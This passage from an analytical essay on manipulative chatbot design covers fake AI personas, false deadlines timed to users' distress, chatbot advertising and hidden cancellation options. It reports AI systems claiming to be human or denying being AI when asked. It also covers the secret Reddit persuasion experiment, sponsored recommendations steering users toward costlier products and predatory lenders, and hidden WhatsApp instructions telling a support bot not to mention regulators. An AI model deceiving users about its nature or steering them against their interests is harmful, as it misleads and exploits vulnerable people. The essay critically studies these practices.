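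These claims are harder to call false than Claire's career, because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings at all. But some of them have a part that can be checked. Ikeda and Ishikawa built a companion called Lita and ran it for about a month in the office chat of nine colleagues in Japan. Lita's memory had three layers: facts about each user, patterns in that user's behavior, and Lita's first-person account of how it was changing. The researchers used that account to draw up a self-portrait, which included the claim that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations.

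Four months later they found that two of the three layers had never worked as designed. The software was supposed to strengthen an old observation whenever a similar one came in. It compared observations by splitting them into words at the spaces, but written Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. So the process meant to produce the "growth" never ran, and the records did not support this claim.

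Lita's users mostly weren't fooled. Only one of the nine agreed that it was changing and growing, and several described it in words like "a passer-by". They rated its memory of past conversations fairly highly, and the layer that stored facts did work. This is mildly reassuring, but the nine were IT consultants trying out a colleague's project, and Lita had the persona of a schoolchild who wrote a sentence or two at a time. A lonely person using a chatbot designed for romance might be much easier to convince.

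### False crowds

Ten strangers who separately recommend a product are better evidence than one person who recommends it ten times. Fake personas make one source look like many. The reader takes them for independent people and buys the product or changes their mind, unable to judge how many sources there really are. Shops were already inventing customers when Mathur and colleagues crawled the web for dark patterns, but a language model can give each invented customer a writing style, a life story and answers to follow-up questions.

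In the best-known case, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the forum's moderators made it public in April, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The team said that people had reviewed the comments before they were posted. Willison wrote of dozens of accounts, while heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts made more than a thousand comments. The invented people included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

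Users of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure success. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers claimed in their draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those written by people. They also wrote that no user had suggested that AI might have written the accounts' comments.

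That figure does not isolate the effect of the invented identities, because it compares AI comments with human ones, which could also have differed in how well they argued, how polite they were and which posts they answered. An honest AI account might have won many of the same awards. A typical reader may also have seen only one of the personas. Someone who read a single comment by the supposed trauma counsellor was misled about what that person had lived through. Across the forum, one team was posting as a number of people who seemed to have nothing to do with each other.

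The dispute over ethics was mainly about consent. The moderators wrote in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that their rules forbid undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused if the researchers had asked. The researchers replied that the topic's importance justified breaking the rules, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators also disputed the need for the study, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's data without experimenting on its users. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university promised an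 investigation and said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

The Reddit researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, but the romance-scam experiment faced the same problem and handled it better. Its volunteers had agreed to be in a study of online relationships, screening kept out people in severe distress, and everyone learned the truth at the end and could have their data deleted. The people on Reddit had not agreed to be in any study, and some were presumably discussing abuse with someone they believed was a survivor.

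### Asking the chatbot

A user who suspects that a seemingly human persona is an AI can ask. In *Disclosure By Design*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They asked six models the question in 20 different wordings, under various system prompts. With a system prompt that only specified a helpful assistant, every model except EVI, from the voice-AI company Hume, said it was an AI almost every time.

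A simple persona changed the results. When told "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", most of the models admitted to being AI less than half the time, although the prompt didn't ask them to hide anything. When the prompt did tell them not to say they were AI, all six admitted it in under 1.5 percent of text conversations. When the researchers added a line telling the models always to disclose when asked, the rate still stayed below 25 percent. Gressel and colleagues got a similar result with the prompt from their scam agent. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five blunt questions, such as "Are you a bot?", putting each question to each model 20 times, and the models didn't admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

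These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but some products on sale do not. In *The Ticker Tape*, written for the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), the law scholar Phillips reports asking seven chatbots on five services in early November 2026 whether they were human. Five said yes, more or less. One on the companion app Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", and one on Nomi "definitely" thought it was human. A Kindroid character said it was human, "mostly", because time travel complicated things. Pi said it was an AI. A second chatbot on Nastia said it was not quite human, so one service gave opposite answers depending on the character. Phillips asked each chatbot only once or twice, so the test can't establish how often chatbots claim to be human, but it shows that some were still giving the answer Wongbandue got in 2025 well over a year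 later.

### Hard cases

One of the chatbots that told Phillips it was human was playing Oscar Wilde on Character.AI. A user who opens a chat with Wilde knows that he died in 1900, so the answer gives them no false belief and the persona isn't fake. But a user's state of mind can change. Someone may start a romance with an invented character as a game and, months later, sincerely ask whether it is human.

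Gausen and colleagues address this by separating identity from role. A chatbot can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" because those are parts it can play. But it should always answer "Are you human?" truthfully, even in the middle of a story. This will occasionally spoil a joke, but that seems a small drawback, since a user who wanted the fiction can return to it, while a user who really didn't know has learned something important. The researchers also considered a fixed safe phrase that would make any system disclose that it is an AI, but rejected it, partly because inexperienced users wouldn't know the phrase.

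Giving a customer-service chatbot a name like Sam is usually fine. Some customers will think Sam is a person, particularly on the phone, where there is no screen to show a label. This mistake makes no difference if they only want their account balance. It matters if Sam claims to have had the same credit card for years and never regretted it, because a customer might sign up based on that claim. It also matters, though less obviously, if a customer sits through a long sales pitch because they feel it would be rude to hang up on Sam.

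A chatbot that has clearly said it is an AI may still write "I'll miss you". Many users will read this as a polite convention, like "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter, and then it does no harm. But if the line appears only when someone tries to cancel, and they stay because they feel sorry for the chatbot, it is a fake persona even though the company never hid that it was an AI. Such pleas at the moment of leaving belong with repeated pressure. How false the line is depends on the details. An ordinary chatbot that says it spent the evening thinking about someone is wrong, because it wasn't running then. Lita's software did generate a candidate "thought" about each user every few minutes, so "I was thinking of you" would at least have referred to something in its logs.

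### Whether disclosure removes the influence

Many people would address fake personas by labeling AI, so that no one mistakes a machine for a person. Several US states now require such notices. The case against the chatbot Billie rests largely on this reasoning. Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real, and a truthful answer might have kept him at home.

The chat did, however, begin with a label saying that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, near a blue tick that suggested she was a real person. Gausen and colleagues add that people stop noticing labels they see often. Some products make the problem worse, such as the companion app Linky, where it is harder to tell human messages from AI ones.

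Even when people notice an AI label, they can still hold other false beliefs about the persona. The label doesn't correct an invented record of treating patients or show that a dozen accounts have one owner. If every Zurich comment had carried an AI label, readers would have known that the rape survivor was invented, but not how many people were behind the accounts.

People respond socially to machines even when they know they are dealing with machines. Gausen and colleagues point to experiments from the 1990s in which people were polite to computers and attributed stereotypically male or female expertise to machines based on the gender of their voices. Later work suggests that a synthetic voice gives a stronger sense of a person than text does, even to listeners who know the voice is artificial. Diep cites a 2024 user study in which an authoritative style raised people's trust in a chatbot,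 while telling them beforehand that the chatbot could be inaccurate did not lower their trust.

This reply is correct but limited, because being polite to a machine is very different from getting on a train to meet it. Lita's users knew they were dealing with software, and most did not believe what it said about their relationship. An experiment could settle the matter by giving two groups the same persona and the same request, telling only one group that the persona was an AI, and comparing how many people in each group complied. The romance-scam study came close, but it had no informed group. Until someone runs that experiment, the reasonable view is that a prominent label and a truthful answer would prevent many cases like Wongbandue's but do much less about Claire's career or a chatbot's claims of loneliness.

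### Signs of a fake persona

A user who asks "Are you human?" can almost certainly trust the answer "No, I'm an AI," but "yes" is very weak evidence, because a chatbot instructed to hide that it is an AI would also say it. Even a video call is weaker evidence than it seems, since some scam operators use deepfakes or a stand-in. It is safer to check something outside the conversation, such as a professional register.

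Small slips are worth taking seriously. The AI agent in the romance-scam study sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and volunteers readily accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". One volunteer asked the agent directly about AI and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this mostly to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than becoming suspicious without being told that one is an AI.

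| False belief | What a user can see | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is human | Claims to a body, a home or a past | Instructions to hide being an AI; false answers under the product's real prompt |
| The speaker is an expert | Credentials that no outside register confirms | A career written into the prompt, or one that the model makes up when asked |
| The speaker has feelings or needs | Hurt or longing that appears when the user refuses or leaves | Logs showing that the process behind the claim never ran |
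| Many people are speaking | Very little, except perhaps new accounts with convenient life stories | One operator behind many accounts |

An auditor has to test the product as the company runs it, including its persona. Diep's models would have passed almost perfectly without their professional roles. The auditor should ask the persona about its training and experience as well as "Are you an AI?", and should review whole conversations rather than single messages. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting chats through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them because each message looked like ordinary friendliness.

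Checking an AI companion's claims about its inner life requires access to the company's records. Ikeda and Ishikawa's method is to take each claim a companion makes about itself, work out what would have to happen in the software for it to be true, and check whether that happened. The result can be "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved". For a sentence like "I love you", it will often be "unresolved", and a company that can't show the claim is supported has little excuse for using it to keep a customer.

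## Urgency aimed at an inferred vulnerability

The budgeting app could drop the Claire persona, write to Dana openly as a chatbot, and still use the midnight offer to hurry her into renewing.

The pattern has three steps. The system infers a user's state, such as debt, grief or loneliness. It chooses a moment when that state is likely to affect a decision, then asserts a false or exaggerated deadline or loss. An ordinary countdown timer uses only the last step. The first two steps may be kind if the last is absent, as when a chatbot detects that someone sounds upset and slows down.

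### How the steps work in conversation

The first step doesn't require a system built to detect debt, because Dana's old questions about overdraft fees can shape the offer once they are in the prompt, even if no record says she is in debt. A company can also do this on purpose, by having one model label each message for mood or money trouble and pass the label to the model that writes the reply.

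Urgent messages are easier to time in a chat than on a website, because users often start the chat when they are vulnerable. Dana opens the app at ten at night because she is worried, so the chatbot does not have to work out when to pressure her. The software around the model can also hold back a notification until the evening, or an advert until the conversation reaches a certain subject. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) describes a planned Microsoft feature that would base adverts on a whole session with its Copilot chatbot, instead of only the latest message as before. In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, Pandey (2026) imagines systems that learn to send prompts when people are tired or distracted and show time-sensitive messages to users who hesitate, but does not measure whether anyone runs such a system.

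The false claim can be about a loss instead of a deadline. Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot could threaten to erase a user's history or custom persona unless the user upgrades. Games already charge players to keep what they have, but the researchers had not seen chatbots do this. Unlike a countdown clock on a web page, a chatbot can also defend its claim when questioned. If a user asks why an offer ends at midnight, the chatbot can invent a billing cycle that closes then.

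### Why a worried person is easier to hurry

Experiments on scarcity go back at least to *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975), in which Worchel, Lee and Adewole asked students to rate cookies from a jar. Students rated the cookies as more desirable when the jar held two than when it held ten. Deadlines seem to work partly by removing the option of deciding later. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Consumer Choice Deferral* (1999), found that people under time pressure were less likely to put off a difficult choice between products.

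These effects do not always occur. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a costly data-protection service, using a different dark pattern for each group. Hiding information and obstructing refusal both got more people to accept, but messages telling them to act now did not. This may be because most of these people had no particular worry to exploit.

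Worry about money may make thinking harder. For *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani and colleagues asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall how they would pay for a car repair, then gave them reasoning tests. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair was cheap, but the poorer shoppers did worse when it was expensive. Researchers have since disagreed about how well findings of this kind hold up. If this one does, the chatbot's remark about a bad month could impair Dana's judgement before she reads the deadline.

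None of these experiments combined the two. A direct test would give a false deadline to some people who had just been thinking about their debts and to others who hadn't, and compare how much it influenced each group. Without such a test, the claim that the combination is worse than a timer shown to everyone rests mostly on reasoning. Most people who see a shop's timer are reasonably calm, but Dana gets her deadline when she is least likely to check whether it is real, and it leaves her no time to sleep on the decision or ask a friend. A timer on a large shop may still do more harm in total because many more people see it. The later section on personalization covers whether tailored messages are more persuasive in general.

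### What a mediocre detector is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of an app's users are in distress. A detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not in distress | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 people flagged, 80 (about 47 percent) are in distress, so more than half the flags are wrong. When the state is rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct. If only 1 percent of users were in distress, about 7 flags in 100 would be right.

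A doctor with a test like this would order a second one before treating anybody, because treating healthy people harms them. The company has no such reason to check. The false deadline adds only a sentence to a reply the chatbot is already writing, so pressing all 170 people costs the company nothing extra, and a few of the other 90 may renew too.

The detector is valuable only if pressure drives some customers away. Otherwise, the company could press all 1,000 users, as a shop with a countdown timer does. Let *g* be the average gain from pressing a distressed user and *c* the average loss from pressing anyone else. Pressing everyone is profitable only if 100*g* is greater than 900*c*, so *c* has to be below about 0.11*g*. Pressing only the flagged users is profitable if 80*g* is greater than 90*c*, so *c* can be as high as about 0.89*g*. A detector can therefore make pressure profitable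 when pressing everyone would lose money, even if most of its flags are wrong.

### How well language models read people

Models infer some things about people much better than others. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2024), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess personality traits from Facebook posts. The guesses had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers, which is too weak to reveal much about any one person. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked models to infer facts such as location, age and income from Reddit users' posts. The best model was right about 85 percent of the time, but human labellers created the answer key by reading the posts, so it covered only facts that a careful reader could work out. Current models are probably better at both tasks.

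*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison for distress. The study used Gemini 3 Flash to label about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and chatbots, and its categories for users included distress with an outside cause, internal distress and requests for help. The researchers compared a sample of the model's labels with those of two team members. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.70 with one researcher and 0.59 with the other, and the two researchers scored 0.66 with each other. So an inexpensive model could label these conversations, including the chatbot replies, about as consistently as a person. But neither the model nor the researchers knew how the users really felt, and both would miss distress that users hid in what they typed.

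Models also respond to hints of a user's wealth or hardship. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise equal one. On average, the models recommended it 64.1 percent of the time to users whose requests implied a privileged background and 48.6 percent of the time to users whose requests implied a disadvantaged one.

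But when the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user's question made a loan relevant, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71 percent of the time.

### Evidence of real use

The evidence that any company runs all three steps in a chatbot is weak. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies target users when they are vulnerable. This is only mildly reassuring, because proof of targeting would be in the companies' own records.

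The best-known case involves a leaked Facebook document that two of the company's Australian executives had prepared for a large bank. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported that the document described how Facebook could tell from posts, photos and interactions when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless", and when they needed a confidence boost. Facebook called the report misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used it to target adverts.

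If the reply is accurate, the leak shows only that a company advertised its ability to do the first step. But Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had shared such information with advertisers, and that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see adverts for beauty products. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. Neither account mentions invented deadlines.

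#### Requests for data at anxious moments

Joshi and colleagues found chatbots asking for more information when users were likely to be anxious. Websites do something similar when they ask for a postal address and a second email just after someone has reset a password, when they are thinking about security and likely to comply. In the researchers' test, a user asked ChatGPT for help understanding lab results, and it invited them to share the details of their report but suggested leaving out their name and ID number. A good pharmacist might say much the same, and reading the report could well help, so this example is weak evidence of manipulation. The researchers make a stronger case about pop-ups that appear only after a sensitive question and offer file uploads to people who create an account.

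#### Advertising in chatbots

Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, had to use speculative examples to discuss adverts shown to people who ask chatbots about sensitive subjects. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In August, Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that the system chose adverts by the topic of the current conversation and did not use past chats or memories. By October, OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) told advertisers that the system could also use signals from a user's wider ChatGPT activity, if the user had ad personalization on, to reach people "at the right moment". That probably means when someone is comparing tents rather than grieving, but OpenAI is still selling advertisers the second step of the pattern.

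OpenAI has rules against obvious abuse of this kind. A June 2026 copy of its *Ad policies* defines "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship, which are largely the conditions this pattern exploits. However, Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that since April OpenAI no longer blocks adverts by default in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, though it still does so in sensitive conversations.

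A rule like this works only if software can recognise grief or hardship, so protecting people requires the same inference as exploiting them. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how ChatGPT could reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The errors that matter here are missed cases, because those users would still see the adverts. The detector in the example would miss 20 of every 100 distressed users.

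Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reports that advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers and target adverts at the matching ChatGPT users. OpenAI responded that a list needs at least 25,000 matches before an advertiser can use it this way, and that advertisers can't see who matched. These limits prevent a company from singling out Dana, but a company whose adverts are otherwise allowed could still upload a long list of people who have missed payments.

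Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers ran 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 adverts. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get adverts. The odds fell by about 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of household income, so an account with $50,000 more income would have little more than a third of the odds. The study can't explain why, but differences in the accounts' conversations could be part of the reason. Most of the adverts were for ordinary retailers and information services, and ChatGPT kept them clearly separate from its answers.

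Other companies also use sensitive information to place adverts, or could. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) reports that when researchers searched the store for terms about health, sexuality and religion, the first result was always an advert matched to the search, even with personalized adverts switched off. Meta has announced that it will use conversations with its AI tools to target adverts in most countries. It says that it will exclude sensitive topics such as health, but *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how Meta will screen them. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of web traffic from AI chatbots, found that 15 services shared conversation links or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media companies. These cases show that information about vulnerable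 moments is commercially available, but they don't show anyone adding a false deadline.

#### The 2026 audit of vulnerable conversations

Chu and colleagues come closest to observing what chatbots do when users are struggling. They collected conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users, and others in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. They then estimated how likely each system was to respond in a given way to a given kind of message. When users described internal distress, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, Replika asked questions, and Character.AI showed no dominant approach.

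Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, it also became more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere. A system tuned to exploit distress would presumably keep them talking. But the researchers sorted chatbot replies into seven categories, such as advice, emotional validation and agreement, and none covered selling or deadlines, so a sales pitch would have been counted under one of those seven. The GPT-4.1 conversations also took place in a study with a minimal system prompt and nothing to sell. The audit is therefore not evidence that companion apps leave vulnerable customers alone, though adding a category for offers and deadlines would make this easy to check.

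### Hard cases

Dana's app could make its deadline true by actually withdrawing the half-price offer at midnight. The earlier warning about her rent was acceptable because that date didn't depend on the app, whereas the company sets this one itself. Giving every customer who tries to cancel a week to accept is ordinary selling. But if customers who show signs of debt get two hours, the deadline fits the manipulation pattern even though it is real, because it makes their situation seem more urgent than it is.

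A message with a crisis-line number also relies on inferring a vulnerability and choosing the moment. It is urgent and uninvited, and with the detector above, more than half of the people who got it wouldn't need it. Someone quoting song lyrics might be briefly annoyed, but reaching the people who do need it matters more. Human reviewers couldn't do the job alone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. It would be different if the chatbot wrote that it was the only one who could help tonight, because that would threaten a desperate person with a false loss and discourage them from calling.

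A discount offered to someone in debt is harder to judge. If Dana wants the app, half price helps her, and withholding cheaper terms from people short of money would hardly be kinder. The test is what she has to give up for the discount. A publicly listed reduced rate with no expiry date or minimum term leaves her as free as before. But the company is using her lack of money to sell her another debt if it offers the discount only after she mentions overdrafts and makes her accept a twelve-month contract that night to get it.

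### Whether the inference alone wrongs someone

If the app infers that Dana is in debt but does nothing with that information, her choice is unaffected, so by the four conditions of reflective choice the app has not manipulated her. She may still feel wronged, because she never told the app about her debt and might not have wanted it inferred.

A complete ban on inferring vulnerability would be odd. Friends, teachers and shopkeepers constantly notice things that people haven't told them, and a chatbot that couldn't do the same would give worse advice and never offer a crisis line. Researchers may also have good reasons to make such inferences. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, concerns how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people.

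The App Store study draws the line in a better place. The company has to use people's search terms to find the health apps they want, but they have not agreed to let it use those terms to choose adverts. On this view, the app may use Dana's question about overdraft fees to answer it, and perhaps to answer later ones about her budget. Passing a guess about her debts to the part of the system that makes renewal offers serves a new purpose, and doing so without telling her wrongs her even if no offer follows. This is a breach of privacy, though, and calling it manipulation would blur the difference between knowing someone's weakness and using it against them. The 90 people flagged by mistake have a related complaint, because the company has recorded something false about them.

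### Visible signs

Users can't see what a system has inferred about them, but they can often notice when a deadline appears at a suspicious time. The clearest sign is an offer that expires soon, appears just after someone has mentioned trouble or tried to leave, and isn't on the company's public price page. Another is a warning about a loss that plays on a known worry but gives no figure or date that anyone could check, such as "a bad month to be without help".

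The simplest way to test a deadline is to wait. If the same offer is there the next morning, the deadline was false, and if it has gone, the user has usually lost only a discount. Asking the chatbot for a table of the price, renewal date and terms also helps. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examined the sponsored-flight experiment, reports that a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. It didn't test false deadlines, and a chatbot could put a false date in a table too, but vague threats are harder to present that way.

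An auditor can get much better evidence by adapting the earlier test with two versions of Dana's records. The auditor uses one account to ask about overdraft fees and an otherwise identical account to ask about savings rates, then tries to cancel both. If the first account gets more false deadlines over many runs, the system is using signs of debt to decide whom to hurry. The company's own records could show how it does this, for instance by passing a label for mood or hardship to the software that makes the offers.

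## Hidden decline controls

Suppose Dana waits until morning and finds the half-price offer still there. She now knows the deadline was false, but she still has to cancel, and neither of her two buttons lets her do that.

A company hides a decline control when it omits the refusal, disguises it, makes it harder than accepting, or words it so that choosing it feels shameful. Dana's app does at least two of these. None of its buttons lets her refuse, although "Remind me tomorrow" looks a little like a refusal, and typing the command to decline takes far more effort than renewing with one tap. A third button reading "Give up on my savings" would let her leave, but its wording would shame her for doing so.

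### How a refusal disappears from a conversation

On a screen, a hidden decline control is usually pale grey text, a tiny cross in a corner, or a cancellation page several menus deep. A tester can take a screenshot of any of these, but in a conversation there may be nothing to capture.

Many chat products show short suggested replies that users can tap instead of typing. Suppose an assistant offers a storage upgrade and suggests "Tell me more", "How much is it?" and "Sounds good". Users can still decline by typing "no", but typing on a phone is slower than tapping, and some people will probably assume the buttons are the only possible answers.

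A bot can also fail to recognize a request to cancel. Older customer-service bots match each message to a fixed list of topics, so if cancellation isn't on the list, rephrasing the request won't help. A current language model will easily understand "I'm done with this, stop charging me", but it can't end a subscription unless developers connect it to the billing system and give it a function that cancels. If they give it functions only for discounts and pauses, it will probably steer customers toward those, even if no instruction tells it to retain them. It may also write that it has cancelled the plan when it hasn't, and the customer won't find out until the next charge.

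Hidden decline controls are hardest to notice when an assistant doesn't mention a right the user has. Everything in the answer can be true, and only a user who already knows about the right would see that it is missing.

#### The WhatsApp help pages

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes instructions of this kind. Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, read the code of all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of text, spread over 80 pages, that never appeared on screen.

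One block concerned people who wanted to delete their accounts but had lost their phones. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app on their main phone. The visible text stated that WhatsApp generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The hidden text instructed an AI to repeat this and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also instructed the AI not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually. A second block barred the AI from citing privacy laws once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user brought up those laws.

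The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a regulator and ask for their data to be erased. WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes in its help pages were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them appear there. It said it did not want its chatbots to offer legal advice.

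That is a reasonable aim, because a chatbot can get the law wrong. The second block also told the chatbot to send people with legal questions to a qualified professional. But mentioning that a regulator exists, as the privacy policy does, is hardly legal advice. Complaining to a European data protection authority is also free, unlike hiring a lawyer.

Nobody outside WhatsApp knows whether the chatbot followed these instructions, because Redact read only the notes, not the chatbot's answers. Redact also has a commercial interest in stories about accounts that are hard to delete, though the Internet Archive's copies of the pages confirm that the notes were there. Most of the 102 blocks were harmless, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. The case is good evidence that someone wrote instructions not to mention a right, but it doesn't show that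 any particular user missed out on that right as a result.

### What friction does to refusals

Suppose 1,000 customers want to decline, and the company makes them go through four screens to do it. A tenth of the people who reach each screen give up there. The first screen leaves 900 people, the second 810, the third 729 and the fourth 656. So 344 people, about 34 percent, fail to decline. If a share *p* gives up at each of *n* screens, the share who fail is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With seven screens and the same one-tenth rate, more than half would fail.

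Each screen can look harmless on its own. The fourth screen stops only 73 people, and a manager could easily defend it as a chance to mention a discount. In a chat, each extra question has the same effect as an extra screen.

The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to give up, which makes the total too high. If half the customers would never give up and the other half have a one-in-five chance of giving up at each screen, the first screen still stops 100 people. All four together stop about 295, because many of the people likely to give up have already left before the later screens.

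#### Cookie banners and other experiments

Cookie banners provide some of the best evidence that hiding a refusal changes what people do. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues showed different banners to 40 people as they browsed the web. Moving the opt-out button off the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. In larger experiments for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, Utz and colleagues had also found that nudges in a banner's design had a large effect on people's choices.

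The researchers controlled how the banners varied, so the designs very probably caused the differences. But most people care little about cookies and want the banner gone, while someone trying to stop a monthly charge would presumably put up with more screens.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment with a costly data-protection service is closer to a purchase. When people had a plain choice, about 11 percent accepted. Another group saw a button marked as recommended beside one for "other options", and faced further questions if they tried to refuse. About 26 percent of that group accepted. With more aggressive obstruction, the figure rose to about 42 percent. The aggressive version made people angry, but the milder one caused little resentment, so a company could use it to more than double its sales without many complaints. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) note in *SusBench* that less educated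 people were more susceptible in this experiment.

Guo and colleagues also compared kinds of dark pattern. They used a browser extension to add the patterns to real shopping, food and travel websites, then gave 29 people tasks to do there. People avoided hidden information, preselected options and trick wording less than half the time. They avoided confirm-shaming more than 85 percent of the time, and did equally well with false hierarchy, where one option looks much more important than the other. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because people can still choose a rudely worded or tiny option once they have seen it, but can't choose one they don't know about.

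#### Amazon's cancellation flow

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but leaving took six clicks over four pages with fifteen options. On those pages, Amazon reminded them of the benefits they would lose and offered them other plans. Staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the lawsuit. In September 2025 the company settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, though the case also covered how it had signed people up.

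Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that cancellations had at one point fallen by 14 percent after Amazon introduced Iliad. That drop is well below the 34 percent in the example with four screens, and it includes both people who gave up and people who saw a cheaper plan and preferred it. Companies often, and reasonably, defend retention offers by pointing to the second group, but a single page with the offer and a working cancel button would serve those people just as well.

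### The audit of five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues looked for missing and disguised choices in AI companion apps. They listed more than 130 apps and chose five widely used ones that focused on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

One researcher followed a script for each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created or chose a character. In the second, they went through the whole app, including every setting, before paying for anything. In the third, they bought some of the app's virtual currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see what notifications it sent.

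The annotators then went through the recordings with a list of questions. Four of these concerned choice architecture. They asked whether a reasonable option was missing, whether the app restricted the user in some other way, whether it presented options asymmetrically, and whether it distracted the user from a choice by other means. The annotators recorded 100 dark patterns of these kinds:

| Kind of dark pattern | Replika | Nomi | HiWaifu | Linky | Paradot | All five |
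|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable option is missing | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| The app restricts the user in another way | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| The options look unequal | 9 | 14 | 8 | 17 | 5 | 53 |
| The app distracts the user from a choice | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| All kinds | 24 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 13 | 100 |

Asymmetric presentation accounted for 53 of the 100 cases, and nearly 68 percent of those 53 involved buttons. A typical example was a large "subscribe" button with a small "X" as the only way to decline. Linky mostly made the option to decline hard to see, while Replika more often left it out.

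The researchers also found that all five apps had default settings that worked against users, such as public profiles or a paid chat model when a free one was available. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. Four of the apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe. The privacy policies of Linky and Nomi omitted information that European law requires about users' data rights, so users might not learn from them that they could refuse anything.

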